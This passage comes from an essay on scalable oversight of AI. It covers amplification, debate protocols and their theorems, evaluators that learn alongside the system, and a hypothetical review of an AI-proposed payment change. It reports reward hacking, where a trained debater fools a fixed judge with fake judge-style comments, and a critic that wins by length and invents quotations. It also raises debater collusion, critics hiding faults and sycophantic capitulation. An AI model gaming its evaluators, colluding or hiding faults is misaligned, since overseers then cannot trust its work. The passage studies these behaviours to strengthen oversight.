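One system proposes a plan and another searches for the best objection to it. The person only has to decide whether the plan survives that objection, which may be much easier than searching through every possible objection. Each further level of assistance adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula.

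People also have to divide the evaluation so that nothing important is left out. If no assistant checks whether a novel copies an existing one, the novelist may learn to plagiarise. Leike and colleagues suggest that one system could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for gaps.

In a chain of evaluators, errors might build up from level to level. If each of ten levels independently passed on a sound judgment 95% of the time and any failure spoiled the result, the chain would work about 60% of the time. Systems that look for mistakes made at lower levels might prevent this. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats each level as a game between a guard and a usually more capable opponent who tries to escape. It relates each player's skill at the game to general ability, because a weaker guard may still win if the game favours guards.

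A small experiment suggests that assistance can make up for particular human weaknesses. *evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* simulates overseers with known flaws in a word game based on Codenames. With a suitable technique, the trained model could learn the right goal even from an overseer who misread or mispredicted things, though mistakes in the overseer's one remaining job still mattered. The experimenters chose the flaws, so they knew what the assistance had to correct, but in real use developers may not know where people's judgment fails.

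### Amplification by splitting questions

Christiano proposed amplification as a way to strengthen the overseer. A person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of a model answer them, and she combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce her combined answer directly. In the next round, the improved model helps her, so she can take on harder questions. Recursive reward modelling is a variant in which the model learns from rewards instead of by imitation.

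If each question splits into five, then after four rounds one answer could draw on 625 small questions, although the person never combines more than five answers at a time. This assumes that hard questions divide into pieces that someone can answer without seeing the whole. The answers must also be very accurate. If each of the 625 is right 99.9% of the time and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion is right only about 54% of the time. Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano also applies, since a person who checks each piece may not notice what the pieces do together.

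### Debate

In debate, a second system helps the evaluator by criticizing the first one's work. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The assumption is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute when a capable opponent can point out the flaw.

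*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. A reviewing system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The coding system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle the argument by checking which version the company runs, without understanding the whole program.

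But a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can quickly prove that the number isn't prime, but the proof doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. If he can only guess which range to challenge, his chance of being right is about 1 in 10. His chance of following the flaw through three such rounds is about 1 in 1,000.

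Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore had Bob give each of Alice's claims a probability. Alice must then pick one that she thinks he has misjudged and say whether his figure is too high or too low. Her reward grows with his error. In the example, Bob thinks exactly one range contains a factor but doesn't know which, so he can give each range a 90% chance of containing none and still say that Alice's overall claim is almost certainly false. Alice doesn't know which range it is either, so the one she picks probably contains no factor, and Bob's error is only about 0.1. If she repeats the trick within that range, his error shrinks to about 0.01.

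The drawback is that Alice can also lose with a correct argument if it is too fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure fragility with a number *ρ*. If each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. A proof that needs all of its 20 steps has a *ρ* of 20, so a 1% chance of error in each step could mean a 20% chance that the conclusion fails. If the question is instead whether most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did, *ρ* is 4. A 1% chance of error about each study then means at most a 4% chance that the conclusion fails.

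The main theorem compares Alice's average payoffs in a debate with *d* levels:

honest Alice with a sturdy argument: at least 1 ÷ *ρ*^(*d* + 1)

any Alice against a good Bob: at most P(her answer is right) ÷ *ρ*^(*d* + 1) + *η*

Bob can reduce *η* by doing more computation. Once it is small enough, an Alice who is often wrong can't earn as much as an honest one with sturdy arguments. The second bound holds even when the wrong Alice's argument is fragile or hides its flaw, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good work rather than accepting bad work.

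Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in this theorem in July 2026. The corrected version still requires people to answer the final small question correctly, Alice to know the answers to her own supporting claims, and training to find the strategies the theorem describes. The honest payoff also shrinks quickly as levels are added. If *ρ* is 4, the payoff is 1/256 with three levels and about a millionth with nine, and *η* has to be smaller still. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each level, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

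### What happened when debaters trained

For several years, experiments on debate had mixed results, partly because most didn't train the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined debate without training and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to play both Alice, who solved competition-style maths problems, and Bob, who argued that her solutions were wrong. A smaller Gemini model, which did not change during training, judged each debate eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

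Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She began inserting comments made to look like the judge's, and by 60% of the way through training she was doing this almost every time. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

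| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Checking against the right answers | 77.3% |

Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker. The steady accuracy afterwards matters more than the two-point gain, because it means developers don't have to know when to stop.

Bob did not always argue honestly. In early trials without a word limit, he won nearly every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with a limit, he quibbled about the wording of problems, and he made up quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. Telling him to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because his reward still depended on defeating Alice.

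Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that Bob can do his job even if he is dishonest, like a lawyer who makes the strongest case for a client. Only Alice's first answer is used, so Bob's tricks are harmless if they force her to write solutions that withstand them. This argument is reasonable for maths, where the researchers could confirm that Alice improved. It is less reassuring for questions of taste or values, where a judge may have no way to tell a real objection from a trick. Alice and Bob might also collude, particularly if the model was misaligned before training.

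### Evaluators that learn alongside the system

A judge that never changes gives the system a fixed target. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a reward model for Atari games, froze it and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. When people keep giving feedback during training, the reward model can learn about new ways the agent exploits it.

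This method assumes that the evaluator can correct its mistakes at least as fast as the system finds them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will eventually expose flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent it is. In their results, critics that didn't learn gave no improvement over having no critic, which supports training the critic along with the system. But their judge stayed fixed, so the results don't show what would happen if it also learned.

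In one side experiment, Bob learned to mark Alice's solutions accurately when he was given the right answers and trained on the task. He improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the fixed judge of the truth. So the model was able to judge better, but to learn this it needed the right answers, which developers lack for the hardest tasks.

The evaluator needs fresh human judgments or observed outcomes, above all about the system's newest behaviour. Without them, the evaluator and the system can improve against each other while both move away from what people wanted. Many standards fit the same early examples, and competition doesn't identify the right one. If engineers approve 50 fast, well-documented scripts, the evaluator could learn to value speed when the engineers cared about documentation, or the reverse, and the system would then supply ever harder cases of the wrong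 quality. Qwen3 8B's failure to improve by grading itself is another reason for caution.

### Changing the standard without losing it

People also need to correct the standard itself. Written principles and rubrics make this easy, because anyone can see what changed. But people may gradually adjust the standard to suit the work they have been seeing. Engineers who read many persuasive explanations might decide to award more points for explanations, even though the scripts haven't improved.

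Such drift can be hard to detect. When Wu reversed 10% of the preferences used to train a reward model, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing a sixth to a third of the preferences, depending on the model, halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. Wu recommends consistency checks and asking people to state their criteria before they choose. Engineers could also keep 200 old scripts with known faults and rescore them under each proposed rubric. If a new rubric ranks broken scripts above working ones, they should find out why before adopting it.

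Designers can also specify how to find the standard instead of the standard itself, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. For example, they might ask a system to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The standard can then improve beyond what the designers currently understand, but they have to describe the right kind of reflection and may not recognise the resulting standard as their own.

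Christiano's approval-directed agent requires less of its overseer than Bostrom's ideal reflection, which nobody can carry out. To judge the agent's actions, she needs to know only what the agent knows, and AI assistants could help her learn that today. But the agent's knowledge may include patterns in a billion transactions that no assistant can explain to her, in which case she would again have to judge its plan by whether it sounds right.

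Demski's 2020 essay *Learning Normativity* proposes letting people correct a system at any level. For example, an engineer could tell a system that a script is bad, that its rubric gives too much weight to explanations, or that it has misunderstood her ratings. Demski compares the system's task to learning a language. Children learn to speak correctly although no parent or dictionary is a perfect authority, and they may later decide that some of what they were taught was wrong.

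The last kind of correction changes the meaning of old feedback. Suppose half of all scripts are good. An engineer who reads carefully approves 90% of good scripts and 20% of bad ones, so her approval means that a script is good with a probability of:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

She then tells the system that on Friday evenings she approves 95% of good scripts and 90% of bad ones. The probability that a script she approves on a Friday is good is therefore only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The system can discount all her earlier Friday ratings without asking her to rate the scripts again.

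### The regress objection

The system also has to interpret what the engineer said about Fridays, and she may have been wrong about that too. If every judgment needs a higher judgment to correct it, the process seems to have no end. The same objection applies to assistants. Adding an evaluator means making two systems trustworthy instead of one.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a system that doesn't yet understand feedback can't use feedback to learn how to interpret it. They propose starting with feedback that already works, such as demonstrations and simple comparisons, and using it to teach more complicated forms. They also argue that each assistant has an easier job than the system it helps to judge, so the chain of assistants ends with a job that people can judge unaided.

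Demski accepts that there is no final level where the feedback is perfect. He wants the system to carry lessons from one level to another, so that people don't have to teach infinitely many levels separately. For instance, if the system learns that tired people approve too much, that should affect how it treats a rating, a change to the rubric and a comment about old ratings. But the system still needs a rule for how lessons spread. If its original learning rule treats all criticism as noise, feedback about that rule may not help, just as fully updated deference can leave a faulty rule in control.

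These replies show that people don't need an endless series of evaluators, but they do need to be able to make some judgments reliably without help, such as which version of a library is running or whether a customer paid twice. Debate and amplification are most convincing when a hard question can be reduced to checking facts like these. If people also disagree about the smaller questions, adding levels of evaluation may only make an arbitrary answer look well supported.

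### An illustration: approving a change to a payment system

In a hypothetical example, an online shop loses 2% of its card payments because banks reply too late. An AI system proposes resending any payment request that gets no reply within three seconds. This could charge the customer twice, so the plan gives each payment an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request.

First, a program checks the plan against written rules. The AI system may not alter payment records, give itself new access or edit the software that measures its results. A clever explanation can't exempt the plan from these rules, but none of them covers double payments.

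Two engineers then review the plan before anything runs. They see the same logs as the AI system and write down what could go wrong before they read its explanation. They then score the plan against a rubric. If one of them asks whether every bank recognises the identifiers and the AI system immediately withdraws its plan, that doesn't prove the plan was faulty. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model that corrects a real error looks the same from the outside as one that gives in. The engineers should therefore ask for a test instead of relying on the AI system's answer.

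A separate model acts as a critic. It can use up to 150 words for each objection and must attach a test the engineers can run. It reports that one bank discards identifiers after 24 hours, while the shop's software sometimes resends requests two days later. The engineers confirm this with the bank and change the plan. The shop trains the critic on faults that tests confirm, because a critic rewarded for convincing the engineers might learn Bob's habits.

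The revised plan applies to 1% of payments for 90 days, since customers may take weeks to notice a double charge. Auditors then compare these payments with the rest, using the banks' records so that the AI system can't influence the figures. If the plan charges one customer in 2,000 twice, a random sample of 500 payments has a 22% chance of including a double charge, while a sample of 6,000 has a 95% chance.

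Finally, people revise the rubric. If the audit finds double charges that the review missed, they add a criterion and rescore old plans whose results they know. The AI system may suggest wording but can't approve it. The shop uses the audit to correct the reviewers and the rubric. It doesn't reward the AI system for a good audit, because that would bring back the incentive MONA removes, which is to carry out long, disguised hacks.

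| Part | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written prohibitions | Known dangers that a rule can describe | Anything nobody thought to forbid |
| Review before execution | Bad aims and foreseeable side effects | A wrong plan that looks right |
| Critic | Specific faults that a test can confirm | Faults it can't find or chooses to hide |
| Delayed audit | Bad results that the reviewers didn't predict | Rare harms and results nobody measures |
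| Revision by people | Mistakes that the rubric would repeat | Gradual changes in what people accept |

Some failures could get past all five parts. A fault that affects one payment in a million has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 6,000. The critic may share the planner's blind spots if both come from the same base model. The audit counts double charges but not the customers who stop using the shop. Some damage can't be undone by the time anyone measures it. If the new software writes card numbers to a file that outsiders can read, thieves can copy them on the first day, three months before the audit.
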